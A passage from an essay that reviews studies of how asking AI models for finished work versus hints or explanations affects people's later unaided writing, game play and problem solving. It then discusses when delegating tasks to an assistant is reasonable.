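The equal test scores are also weak evidence that asking for help did any harm. The students had already spent up to two hours reading and writing before they got access to ChatGPT, so it could do little to add to their knowledge or stop them acquiring it. And the knowledge tests did not measure whether they could write a better essay next time.

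The experiment shows how hard it is to offer only one kind of help. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to give advice and not to write essays, but some students pasted its example sentences into their work, which the researchers think may explain part of the improvement. An example sentence is instrumental help if the student studies it and executive help if the student pastes it, regardless of the chatbot's instructions.

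Written comments are easier to keep separate from finished text. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 354 undergraduates in a large course. Human graders commented on the students' work, and students whose graders had suggestions from an AI system produced better revisions than those whose graders had none. The comments addressed gaps in students' knowledge rather than their prose, and the students had to do the rewriting. But no group received a rewritten text, so the trial didn't test whether students learn more from comments than from rewritten text.

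### Remembering the essay and calling it one's own

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, studied 54 people writing essays over four months. They divided the participants into three groups of 18. For three sessions, one group wrote with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no tools. In a fourth session, 18 of the participants switched, so that ChatGPT users wrote without tools and people who had written without tools used ChatGPT. The researchers used scalp electrodes to estimate how strongly activity in different parts of the brain was connected as participants wrote. They also measured what participants remembered afterwards and how far they felt the essays were theirs.

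"Your Brain on ChatGPT" reports that brain connectivity was strongest in people who wrote without tools and weakest in ChatGPT users. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. In the fourth session, former ChatGPT users who wrote alone showed reduced connectivity in some frequency bands. People who had first written alone and then switched to ChatGPT remembered more. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, saw this last group's higher brain activity as a further sign that it may be best to think and draft first and use AI later.

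That is a lot to conclude from 18 people divided between two groups. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on* *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study of this kind would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also point out that people in the fourth session wrote on topics they had written about before. The study had no group that returned to a familiar topic with the same tool, so practice with the topic could explain some of the change. They found that the original paper contradicts itself about who did better at quoting in that session, with the results section favouring the former ChatGPT users and the discussion favouring the others.

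Their criticism of the brain measurements is just as serious. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without clearly explaining how they chose them or corrected for running so many. They also counted connections that were significantly stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer of these connections didn't necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. Weaker connectivity might also reflect lower motivation or a change of strategy, so it isn't a measure of lost ability.

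The difference in quoting is easier to believe, since it resembles what Bergh and Vassar found when they asked students to recall a line of their own code. But people remember sentences they struggled over better than ones they pasted, and word-for-word recall is an odd goal for a writer. If a neighbour challenges the secretary's page at the association's meeting, she needs to remember why she opposed the sale, not her exact words. Stanković and colleagues say participants answered questions about their arguments, but the paper doesn't report the results. The search-engine group also quoted about as well as the group without tools, so using outside help didn't by itself make people forget what they had written.

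Reports of low ownership may simply be accurate. Someone who asks ChatGPT to write most of an essay is right to say it isn't really hers. Stanković and colleagues make a similar point, and add that the questions were about authorship, so the answers can't show that people felt less in control of their thinking. Feeling less ownership is a loss if the writer had a reason to speak personally, as in a best man's speech, but not if the text is a notice about the water.

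How people use the assistant seems to affect this feeling too. beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness* summarises research by Lee, Yin, Jia and colleagues (2026), including an experiment with 269 people. Relying on AI at work reduced people's sense of ownership and their confidence in their ability, but less so when they collaborated with it actively.

### Writing again without the assistant

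People who have just had AI help with one piece of writing may find the next one dull. Wu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments in which more than 3,500 participants did office tasks such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for a first task and then did a second without it (Fortune, 2025). Their intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) fell by 11%, and their boredom rose by 20%. According to Dataconomy (2025), AI improved their work on the first task but not the second, on which they sometimes did slightly worse than participants who had never used it. The AI users also felt more in control when they worked without it.

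This is evidence about mood more than ability. A task may seem duller after an easy one even if the person is no worse at it, and nobody forgets how to write after one assisted email. If the boredom lasts, though, people may ask for finished text next time because writing has become less enjoyable, even when they have good reasons to write it themselves.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. A randomly chosen group could use any AI tools, with ChatGPT already open on their computers, while the others were forbidden to use AI. Everyone then took a knowledge test without AI. A week later, they took another test and wrote a new essay on the same subject, again without any help.

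Students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first knowledge test than students without it, and 5.1 points higher a week later. Their first essays were only slightly better, but the essays they wrote without AI a week later were significantly better in style and more relevant to the question. Having AI available while they learned seems to have helped them write without it. They had spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, which may explain both results. Some of them broke the rules on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for only a modest part of the gain in scores.

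Only about 68% of the students who could use AI used it. The researchers classed these users by their conversations with the AI: 49% used it mainly to explain things, and 32% used it mainly to do the work, often by drafting the essay. Students who used AI for explanations kept their gains on the knowledge test, and their later essays tended to be better. Those who had AI do the work wrote better essays while they had it, but that advantage disappeared completely when they wrote without it.

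This is close to what Nelson-Le Gall's distinction would predict, but the students chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for drafts may have cared less about the subject or been more pressed for time. The group that used AI to do the work was also small, about 23 people if half the students had access to it. Their later essays no longer benefited from the help, but this doesn't show that they wrote worse than they would have if they had never used AI.

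The strongest evidence against a simple rule about finished text comes from a study of cover letters. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) taught 2,238 people five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making it easy to reply. Some participants then practised by improving a badly written cover letter with an AI tool that instantly rewrote it according to the principles. Others improved the letter alone, and the rest had no practice. Finally, everyone rewrote a different letter without AI.

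People who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone (d = 0.38). If scores follow a normal curve, the average person in the AI group did better than about 65% of those who had practised alone. The gap was just as large a day later (d = 0.41). The AI group had typed about a quarter as much during practice and spent less time on it. A day later, people who had practised alone did no better than people who had not practised at all. Most of the 150 people asked to predict the result had expected practising alone to teach more than practising with AI.

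A second experiment, with 2,997 people, compared the AI tool with professional editors, who averaged 25 years' experience and supplied both revisions and comments. People who had practised with the AI later wrote slightly better letters on their own than those who had worked with an editor (d = 0.20), but independent raters were equally willing to interview both groups' imaginary applicants. In a third experiment, people who only looked at a letter the AI had rewritten improved as much as those who had practised with the tool.

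These participants received finished text and learned from it, apparently because it served as a worked example. It probably helped that they had just studied the principles the example followed. Nearly all the participants with the AI tool in the 2,238-person experiment also edited its text before submitting it. But the test was very close to the practice, since people rewrote another bad cover letter and raters scored it on the same five principles. None of them had to work out what they thought, because the letters already supplied the content. Finished text can teach someone to cut a paragraph in half, but a well-written page in favour of selling the garden wouldn't have taught the secretary to ask about the children.

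Few experiments have randomly assigned writers to ask for either a draft or comments, then tested them on a new piece written alone. Contractor and Reyes tested later writing but let students choose their kind of help, and Lira and colleagues' editors gave comments and rewritten text together. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) assigns some people a chatbot from the start and makes others contribute to their essay before they get one, but it then scores them on judging passages, not on writing another essay. There is fair evidence that finished text can teach people to write a familiar kind of document, but very little on whether people who regularly ask for drafts of their arguments get worse at working out what they think.

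## General assistants: does the distinction predict anything when nobody is teaching?

Most people who ask an assistant for a draft, a formula or an explanation aren't taking a course. Suppose a man's dishwasher has stopped with dirty water in the bottom. On a repair course, his instructor would know that he has to clear a blocked drain alone by the end of term, so she might ask him where the water normally goes and let him find the filter himself. A general assistant has no syllabus, and it can't tell whether he wants to learn about dishwashers or only wants his working again. It will usually tell him to take out the filter and rinse it.

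When a man asks an assistant why his dishwasher won't drain and then fixes it using the answer, it is hard to say whether the help was instrumental or executive. Nelson-Le Gall's instrumental help is no more than learners need to solve the problem themselves, and on a course the syllabus defines the problem. Here the problem could be fixing this dishwasher, which he did himself with a little advice, so the help was instrumental. But if the problem was finding out why a dishwasher won't drain, the assistant solved it for him, and the help was executive.

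Asking an assistant also brings less debt or embarrassment than asking a person. *The Effects of Generative AI on Computing Students' Help-Seeking Preferences* (Hou, Mettille and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 47 computing students in 2023 and interviewed eight more. One interviewee tried to give his friends about as much help as he got from them, and said he would feel really bad and might stop if he had to ask someone five more times. With ChatGPT, he pressed the button for a new answer "over and over". Most of the other interviewees also worried about straining friendships.

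The survey suggests that asking another student a single question in private causes little discomfort. Of the 47 students surveyed, about 68% felt comfortable asking ChatGPT for help and 72% felt comfortable asking another student privately, but only 47% felt comfortable asking in front of others. Five students were very uncomfortable asking ChatGPT, more than for any other source of help, perhaps because they thought it was cheating. Seven of the eight interviewees preferred to ask other students, partly because they didn't trust ChatGPT's answers. That reason is probably weaker now, because assistants have become much more accurate since 2023.

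So the debt seems to matter most when someone keeps asking. This is awkward because Nelson-Le Gall thought the harm came from continued reliance, and an assistant will answer the sixtieth question as readily as the first.

### How often people ask for finished work

Anthropic regularly publishes figures on how people use Claude, dividing conversations into automation and augmentation. In automation, Claude completes a task with little input from the user, who may give one instruction ("translate this document") or ask for an email and then for a more casual version. Anthropic describes augmentation as conversations in which the user learns, iterates on a task or gets feedback.

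Augmentation and automation are nearly equally common in ordinary chats with Claude. In November 2025, Anthropic classed 52% of Claude.ai conversations as augmentation and 45% as automation, whereas automation had been slightly ahead in its previous report. Augmentation reached 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*, an article on Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026). Among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, Anthropic found automation in 77% of uses in September 2025, though PPC Land reports that the share had fallen sharply by February 2026.

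Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) classifies conversations by what Claude produced. About half of conversations in Claude's chat app and in Cowork, a version of Claude for longer tasks, ended in written work such as a document or presentation (about a third) or in code or other technical work (about a sixth). Another third produced explanations, guidance and other conversational replies.

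People's requests depend heavily on their purpose. In personal conversations, the most common products were explanations (25%) and recommendations (22%), and only 6% produced a document. Of work conversations, 20% produced a document or report and 9% produced an explanation. Of coursework conversations, 21% produced a document and 20% produced an explanation. So the people with the clearest reason to learn asked for finished documents about as often as people at work did, and for explanations more than twice as often. Some may have wanted the documents as examples to study.

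Automation doesn't correspond neatly to executive help-seeking, or augmentation to instrumental. A landlord who sends a letter back for changes a dozen times is iterating on a task, which can count as augmentation, although all he wants is the letter. A student who asks for a full solution to study has given a single instruction, so her request counts as automation. Someone who asks how tides work out of curiosity is learning, but has no task of their own for Claude to do or help with.

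The category can also change with the software. When people used Claude's chat app or Cowork to produce a blog post or article, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median session that produced one had a single human prompt. Anthropic found that the requests were similar, so people probably wanted much the same thing from both and had less to say to the agent.

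Anthropic also surveyed users and matched about 9,700 of them to samples of their sessions. Of all respondents, 68% reported learning more with AI, and people whose sessions were mostly automated were about as likely to report this as others. As Anthropic acknowledges, this is weak evidence that delegation doesn't harm learning, because people can lose a skill without noticing. The survey also left out infrequent users, and the people who answered it may like AI more than most.

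### Asking for moves in Connect Four and Othello

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, tested whether requests to an assistant predict unaided performance in adults who weren't taking any course. They recruited people online to play the last few moves of Connect Four or Othello, first with an assistant and then alone. The later puzzles needed a similar strategy but had a different best first move, so nobody could repeat what had worked before. The researchers excluded skilled players and people who did badly on a test of writing prompts.

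The assistant was GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. Before each reply, it received a picture of the board and the best next move, so bad advice was unlikely to explain the results. Its instructions were to help players reason for themselves, but allowed it to give answers on request. This made it more like a tutor than most general assistants are, although players could nearly always get a move by asking.

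Three language models labelled every message by majority vote. A message such as "What should I do now?" counted as a solution request, the same thing as a direct-answer request. A message that gave the player's own reasoning, such as "If I go there, they can block my existing diagonal three", counted as thinking aloud. This isn't quite instrumental help-seeking, since a player can think aloud without asking for anything. In both games, 38% of messages were questions like "Is column 3 good?", in which the player suggests a move and asks if it's right. These are hard to call either executive or instrumental.

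In Connect Four, 139 people played one puzzle with the assistant and one without. Li and colleagues called the 79 who made at least two of the three best moves without the assistant "solvers", and the other 60 "strugglers". Solvers thought aloud in a larger share of their messages. When they asked for solutions, they added their own reasoning to only 8.6% of the requests, but strugglers did so in 1.4%. One solver, for example, asked for the best slot and mentioned seeing some risks on the left of the board. Li and colleagues compared every kind of message without predicting which would matter, so they needed a second study to check the result.

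That study used Othello, a game in which players flip each other's discs by trapping them, and the player with more of the 64 discs at the end wins. The 111 players had to send the assistant at least five messages during the first puzzle, then played two more puzzles alone. The table gives the correlation, from −1 to +1, between the share of each kind of message and the number of discs players finished with.

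| Kind of message | Discs with the assistant | Discs alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Solution request | +0.375 | −0.22 |
| Thinking aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |

The +0.375 is unsurprising, because the assistant knew the best moves and people who asked for more of them could play more of them. The score with the assistant is therefore a poor measure of the player's own skill. People who did better with the assistant tended to do worse alone (−0.31).

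The correlation of −0.22 between how often players asked for solutions and how they ranked when they played alone is the closest thing here to a test of executive requests. It is in the direction Nelson-Le Gall would have expected, but it is small, accounting for only about 5% of the variation in those rankings. It was no longer statistically significant once Li and colleagues controlled for thinking aloud and AI use. The estimate stayed negative, at −0.18, so a larger study might find a separate effect. Thinking aloud was the better predictor throughout.

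Li and colleagues picked out four conversations as extreme examples. In one, which lasted 68 seconds, the player opened with "where?!" and then typed "now?" four times. This player won narrowly with 33 discs, but then averaged 24 alone, compared with 28.5 for the typical player. Another player asked whether edge squares are usually better than middle ones and whether corners matter more than edges, but never asked for a move. This player lost the first game badly, with 19 discs, then averaged 36 alone, which tied for the best result in the study.

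In feedback, the second player described the assistant as unhelpful because they had wanted to know the best move as well as the general strategy. Their messages were all instrumental, but part of their goal was executive. The assistant would probably have named the best move if the player had asked.

A third conversation suggests why thinking aloud might help. The player planned to take a square because it would flip the most discs, and insisted that White couldn't then take the corner. The assistant pointed out that White could, along a diagonal. The player replied, "i didnt realise diagonal counts". If the player had only asked for the next move, the assistant would have had no reason to mention diagonals, and the player might have carried the misunderstanding into the later games.

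### Compared with people who had no assistant

Another 100 people played all three Othello puzzles without AI. In the first, they finished with 21.5 discs on average, compared with 27.3 for the people who had the assistant. In the later puzzles, when nobody had it, the people who had used it were ahead by a quarter of a disc, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Li and colleagues then divided the assistant's users by how often they thought aloud and, separately, by how often they asked for solutions. Only the players who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages differed significantly from people without AI, finishing with 1.8 more discs per game. This is some evidence that thoughtful players gained from the assistant. There is no clear evidence that asking for moves left players worse off than having no AI, since even those who asked for solutions most often did not do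 significantly worse.

People weren't good at judging their own performance. After the final games, those who had used the assistant rated their success higher than people without AI did, although the two groups had played about equally well. That is another reason to be careful with surveys like Anthropic's, where people report how much they are learning.

Players who think aloud may also be more careful to begin with, rather than becoming careful by thinking aloud. Li and colleagues adjusted for players' confidence, self-rated skill and whether their first unaided move was the best one, and the link between thinking aloud and later scores hardly changed. But those measures barely predicted later scores even among people who never had the assistant, so adjusting for them can't rule out much.

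The labels for thinking aloud are also less certain. When one researcher labelled the same 65 messages twice, the two sets of labels agreed only modestly on which messages were thinking aloud (0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random labelling mistakes usually make a correlation look weaker than it is, so they are unlikely to have created the result. Longer messages don't explain it either, since thinking aloud still predicted later scores after adjustment for how much people wrote.

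### The same question in different words

Li and colleagues directly tested whether the wording of a message changes the reply. They took real messages from the games, had a language model change one feature of each, and sent both versions to the assistant with the same board and conversation history.

Rewording questions such as "Would a7 be a good move now?" to "What would be a good move now?" raised the share of replies that named the best move from 46% to 94%. The reverse change lowered it only from 94% to 74%, so the assistant often gave the answer even when the question proposed a move. Changing a question about the next move to one about the last move raised the share of replies that described the state of the board from 16% to 94%. Replies from three other models, including one from Anthropic and one from Google, shifted in the same direction, though by different amounts.

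So the players partly decided how much help they got, perhaps without knowing it. A player who types "I'm thinking c8, is that any good?" has shown some thought and may only want reassurance. But messages like this were much more likely than other kinds of thinking aloud to get the best move in reply. The replays show that wording affects the assistant's next reply, but because nobody played a game afterwards, they don't show that different wording would have made anyone a better player.

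### Fractions and reading after the AI is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* found a clearer harm. Its three experiments randomly assigned 1,222 US adults, recruited online, to work with GPT-5 or without AI. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the solution just by typing "answer?". After a series of practice problems, the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip a problem at any time, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers.

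| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pre-test | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to keep only people who could do basic fractions. But people with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. After all exclusions, the AI group had lost only 3% of its members and the other group 26%, so the people left in the group without AI were partly selected for being better at math.

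The second experiment fixed this with three easy problems that everyone did alone at the start, and the gap fell from 17 percentage points to 6, which is about one more unsolved problem for every five or six people. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The third experiment used pairs of short texts, with questions about how one author would respond to the other. The differences in both solving and skipping were larger, but far fewer people took part.

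Some of the loss may come from people trying less, since a skipped problem counted as unsolved. In all three experiments, the gap in skipping is about half as large as the gap in solving. If people could have solved the extra problems they skipped, up to half of the loss came from not trying. The researchers suggest that people who get used to instant answers find ordinary work slow. That seems plausible, but some people may have been annoyed to lose the assistant, and they had no financial reason to carry on. The researchers tested everyone immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day.

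### People who asked for answers and people who asked for hints

After the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had mainly used the AI. The 61% who had used it to get answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had used it for hints or clarification solved 76%, and the 12% who hadn't used it solved 89%. The control group, which never had AI, solved 77%.

This result supports the distinction between executive and instrumental help less strongly than it seems to. The people who turned down the AI scored 12 points higher than the control group, even though both groups did all the problems without it. The AI can't have taught them anything, so they were probably more able or more willing to work. The other groups may also have selected themselves by ability or willingness to work.

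Since the researchers assigned people at random, the AI group would presumably have averaged about 77% without AI, like the control group. If the 37 non-users would still have scored 89%, the other 271 people would have averaged about 75%. They actually averaged 68%, so by this rough calculation, using the AI apparently lowered their average by about seven points.

It is unclear how much of that loss came from asking for answers and how much from asking for hints, because nobody can observe how each group would have scored alone. If the hint users would have scored 76% anyway, they lost nothing, and asking for answers lowered the others' scores from 75% to 65%. But the hint users may have been more motivated people who would have scored 83% alone. In that case both groups lost seven points, the hint users falling from 83% to 76% and the others from 72% to 65%. The results fit both cases,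 and in the second the kind of request makes no difference to the loss.

The pre-test supports the first version, because the hint users scored slightly lower on it than the people who asked for answers. However, the non-users were only about two points ahead of the control group on the pre-test and finished 12 points ahead. The pre-test's three easy questions evidently did not measure something important about the non-users, perhaps their willingness to work through a harder problem, and the hint users could have shared that trait.

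### Why one study found an average loss and the other didn't

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The loss in the second fractions experiment was about a fifth of the typical spread in people's scores. In Othello, a loss of that size would be about 0.6 discs per game, which is about the smallest loss that Li and colleagues' results can rule out. Their results count against a loss as large as the one in the first fractions experiment, but that experiment probably overestimated the loss.

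We also have good reason to expect a smaller loss in Othello. The people who did fractions without AI had 11 or 12 practice problems and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, so anyone who let the AI do the work missed a lot of practice. The Othello players had only one practice game to miss. Their assistant also taught more. About 60% of its replies included a general principle, such as that a corner disc can never be flipped back, and even the player who typed "now?" got a reason with every move.

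The Othello players also had more reason to learn than the participants in the fractions experiments. Their consent form stated that they would play the later games without AI. The fractions participants knew that the AI would be unavailable for some problems, but not when. Their instructions encouraged them to use it, and in the second experiment also stated that they could ask for answers, so typing "answer?" was a sensible response.

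Neither study shows that the kind of request caused the difference in later performance. The fractions and reading experiments randomly assigned who had AI, so they are good evidence that access to it lowered scores on the problems that followed. But people chose whether to ask for answers or hints, just as the Othello players chose whether to think aloud. To settle the question, researchers would have to give everyone the same assistant and randomly assign some people to ask for answers and others to explain their thinking first.

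Even that experiment would have the same limit as both of these studies, because it would measure success by how well people later do the task alone. This assumes that people care about doing it alone. In Othello, asking for solutions went with better results in the first game and worse results in the next two, so it could be a good strategy for a player who cared only about winning the first.

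## When asking for finished work is reasonable delegation

An Othello player who asks for every move, and only wants to win that one game, gets exactly what he wanted. Anyone who calls him over-reliant has to explain what was wrong with getting it that way. Writers who treat executive requests as over-reliance rarely set out their reasoning in full, but it seems to need four premises:

1. The user asks the assistant for the finished product.
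2. Getting the product this way leaves the user less able to do the task alone.
3. The user has good reason to gain or keep that ability.
4. Less help would have served.

If all four are true, the user has lost, or failed to gain, an ability worth having by taking more help than the job required. That is one form of over-reliance. The argument doesn't cover people who accept an assistant's errors, and it only partly covers people who delegate what they had reason to do themselves, such as the best man with his speech.

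### Objections to each premise

It is often hard to tell whether someone has asked for a finished product. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave, gives the example of a user who asks for a word that means happy but may want several to choose from. An earlier edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the equivalent document for OpenAI's models, raises a similar problem about whether an assistant asked for code should explain it in detail or just deliver something that runs. A student may want a complete proof so that she can study it. A critic can reply that the argument is only about the many people who want the product and nothing else. That keeps the premise true, but it means that nobody can count over-reliant people by counting their messages.

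Whether asking for finished work leaves people less able depends on what they would have done otherwise. Without an assistant, the man with the blocked dishwasher might have paid someone to fix it and learned even less about filters. A single request also makes almost no difference to anyone's ability. The best reply is that the harm builds up as asking becomes a habit. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* opens with a mentor whose student asks for the solution to one coding problem after another, until the mentor realises that the student is learning only to rely on help. The paper's experiments give the claim some support, because people given AI did worse once it was gone, but they don't show that the kind of request was the cause. The claim is plausible for people who would otherwise have practised, but weak for people who would have hired someone or given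 up.

Whether less help would have been enough depends on what the help was for. A shop manager who needs the March total by nine o'clock could work it out from a hint, but she might not finish in time. People who practised cover letters with finished rewrites showed that less help isn't always better even for learning, and Nelson-Le Gall herself allowed that some problems call for executive help. An assistant will comment on a draft as readily as it will write one, so it seems that anyone who wants to build an ability seldom has to ask for finished work. But this supports the premise only for people who want the ability or ought to want it.

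The most serious objection is that people have no good reason to learn how to do most things themselves. Adults rely on others for their bread, their boilers and most of what they know. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that relying on other people's knowledge is often rational. Suppose a radiologist tells a woman that her wrist is broken. She would be foolish to put off the plaster cast until she could read the X-ray herself, because that would take years of training and she would probably still read it less well than he does.

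This kind of reliance is reasonable only if the source is good and the person has some grounds for thinking so. The woman knows that a hospital hired the radiologist and that other doctors act on his reports. Someone using an assistant can go by its past results and any tests they can run, which is enough for many everyday requests. But the example is about what to believe, so it doesn't excuse a trainee radiologist who asks the same man about the same wrist and never looks at the X-ray. His answer to the trainee is just as correct, but she has a reason to learn to read X-rays that the patient doesn't have.

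Assistants also weaken a common reason for learning something, which is to save time. Suppose the shop manager would need three hours to learn spreadsheet formulas properly, after which each formula would take her one minute. Without an assistant, each formula takes her 15 minutes, so she would make up the three hours after 13 formulas. With an assistant, each takes two minutes, so she would need 180 formulas to break even. At one every Monday, that is about three and a half years. She may still have good reasons to learn other than saving time.

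The reason to learn the skill also has to be stronger than the reasons to delegate. A father with a feverish toddler and a report due in the morning has some reason to write better, as nearly everyone does, but he has a much stronger reason to finish the report and go to bed.

### What a classroom supplies

Nelson-Le Gall noticed that students are supposed to ask their teachers for help, because giving and receiving help are part of the roles of teacher and student. But schools also expect "ever-increasing displays of individual competence." She used this conflict to explain why asking can feel like failing, since a student who asks may look as if he hasn't benefited from the lesson. The student's role also explains why a tutor can assume that a pupil in a class on fractions has good reason to learn them, without knowing anything else about him.

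A general assistant can't assume this about its users. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat the user like a fairly trusted "adult member of the public" unless the context suggests otherwise, and members of the public have no general duty to get better at things.

The story of the mentor and the coding student is persuasive partly because the learner is a student. Suppose instead that a café owner asks her web developer to fix the booking page, then the menu, then the opening hours. The developer might offer her a maintenance contract, but he wouldn't talk to her about persisting through challenges, as the mentor does with the student. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* concludes that AI systems, like good human collaborators, should sometimes withhold help. That is good advice for general assistants only if their users are more like the student than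 the café owner.

The paper answers this fairly well. Updating a menu is a narrow skill, but persistence is useful to almost everyone, so if using AI reduces it in general, the café owner loses something too. The experiments don't show a general loss, because they tested people only a few minutes later and on the same kind of problem. The researchers urge caution about extending their results to all tasks. If later research found that people who delegate at work also give up sooner on unrelated problems at home, the case for assistants that hold back would be much stronger.

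### Other reasons to do the work oneself

Outside a classroom, the simplest reason to question a request for finished work is the user's own wish to learn. Askell and colleagues treat a request differently if the person has said that they want to improve their abilities. But even a sincere wish to learn doesn't apply to every request. A man learning Spanish who is in a pharmacy in Seville with a sick child needs the right sentence immediately and can practise later. An assistant with a record of his past conversations could easily offer him an exercise instead. OpenAI added several pages about using such context to its Model Spec in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's newsletter article *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model should adapt to a user's history without generalising too much from it or overriding the details of a request.

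An institution can give people a reason to do a task themselves by setting it as practice or as an assessment. A learner driver who can already reverse round a corner perfectly loses nothing by skipping it when her instructor sets it as practice. She still has to do it herself on the driving test, because other people will rely on the result. Similarly, a student who submits an assistant's essay for a mark may mislead everyone who reads her transcript, even if she knows the subject thoroughly. Institutions also set many tasks that are neither practice nor assessment, such as filling in a form to reclaim a train fare, which students have no such reason to do themselves.

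People who have to check an assistant's work have reason to keep the ability to check it, which may take much less skill than doing the work. The shop manager can test a formula on a few rows that she has added up by hand, without knowing how SUMIFS works. A man who needs a card in Japanese explaining his peanut allergy, but doesn't read Japanese, can't test it that way. He could have another assistant translate it back, which would catch some mistakes. As with code, people have less reason to keep the ability to check where tests or a second AI system can reliably catch the mistakes.

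Someone who is likely to lose access to an assistant also has reason to stay able to work without one. People who lose a particular model can nearly always use another, even though models come and go quickly. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's announcements that it was introducing GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in July 2026 and planned to retire it from ordinary chats on 23 December. People are more likely to lose all help for an hour in a particular place, such as an exam room or a client meeting. Being able to work without an assistant matters more when they would need the ability quickly. The shop manager can look up SUMIFS if the assistant is down on Monday, but a nurse has no time to look up how to resuscitate a patient who has stopped breathing.

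A person who presents a judgement as their own has a reason to make it themselves. A manager who writes that an employee isn't ready for promotion may have written two hundred appraisals and be in no danger of losing the skill, but the employee can still fairly expect him to have thought about her year. Once he has, he could let an assistant write the paragraph. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), which presents the same analysis as Sharma and colleagues' paper, suggests that AI's potential to undermine people's own judgement is growing.

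People who need to check an assistant's work, or who might lose access to the assistant, have reason to keep the ability to do the work themselves. But someone who signs a judgement or submits an essay for marking has reason to do that particular piece of work themselves. A critic can therefore object to delegation in these cases without claiming that it makes people less able, and the student couldn't defend herself by showing that she could have written an equally good essay alone.

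### Delegating at work

Arie Nadler's contrast between autonomous and dependent help-seeking seems to fit office work well. A clerk who always asks a colleague to repair his broken spreadsheet never learns to do it himself, and he takes an hour of her time every week. If he asks an AI assistant instead, he still doesn't learn, but he no longer takes up her time. So even good evidence that dependent help-seekers do worse at work would be hard to apply to AI assistants, because some of the harm might come from losing the goodwill of colleagues who are tired of helping.

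Nelson-Le Gall questioned whether older experiments on adults apply to schools, and the same doubt applies to offices. Fisher and Nadler (1976), for example, used a simulated stock market, from which we can learn little about a payroll clerk who has done the same job for nine years.

Nelson-Le Gall also cites research in which people with high self-esteem were less likely than others to seek help if they felt unable to return it. This makes it harder to measure dependence by counting requests. A confident accountant who used to struggle alone because she had nothing to offer the IT department in return may now send an assistant twenty questions a day. The increase may only mean that she can now ask without owing anyone a favor.

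Employers usually want results, so they have less reason than teachers to care how an employee gets them. The exceptions are when they are training somebody or need people who can take over if the usual method fails. A firm that keeps one engineer who understands the old billing system is paying her partly to be able to handle a serious failure. If she lets an agent handle every routine fault for two years, she may do her daily work faster but be less able to help when a serious failure happens.

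### Six requests for finished work

The table separates reasons to be able to do a task from reasons to do it oneself this time. In each case, the person asks an assistant for the finished work.

| Request | Reason to be able to do it alone | Reason to do this one personally |
|---|---|---|
| A student's essay | Strong, if the course teaches people to build an argument | Strong, if it counts towards a mark |
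| A junior developer's first ticket (a small job from the team's list) | Strong, if she will have to understand code like this later | Weak, unless her manager set it as training |
| An expert's throwaway script | Weak, since she can already write one | None |
| A cover letter in a second language | Depends on how much writing the job involves | Some, since the claims have to be true of the applicant |
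| A condolence note | Very weak | Strong |
| A clinician's summary of a patient's notes | Enough to notice a serious omission | Strong for clinical judgements, weak for copying out dates |

The expert's request for a script is the easiest to defend. She needs to rename 900 files once, she could write the code herself, and practising would teach her nothing. If the script might overwrite the originals, she has a reason to check it or copy the files first, but not to write it herself. If she makes a mistake, it will probably be later, because people often keep using scripts that were written for a single job. If a colleague sets this one to run every night, somebody will eventually need to know what it does.

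A student who asks for a finished essay seems clearly to be over-relying on the assistant, though this depends on the course more than people tend to assume. A chemistry student on a compulsory literature module may have little reason to get better at writing about novels, but she still has a reason not to submit someone else's work for a mark. If the lecturer lets students generate a draft and marks them on how they criticise it, asking for the draft is part of the exercise. She might also write her own essay and then ask for a finished one on the same question to compare the endings, which is a good use of the assistant even though she is asking for a direct answer.

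The junior developer is the hardest case. Her ticket is about a report that displays the wrong month, and an agent fixes it in four minutes. The customer is happy, and her employer has the working report it paid for. But teams often give newcomers small tickets to help them learn the code, and the manager may not think to say so. She might also be joining a team where agents write nearly all the code, in which case she needs practice directing and checking agents, which delegating partly provides. Until she knows what her team expects her to learn, she could let the agent fix the report and then spend ten minutes working out why the month was wrong, much as two of Shen and Tamkin's programmers did.

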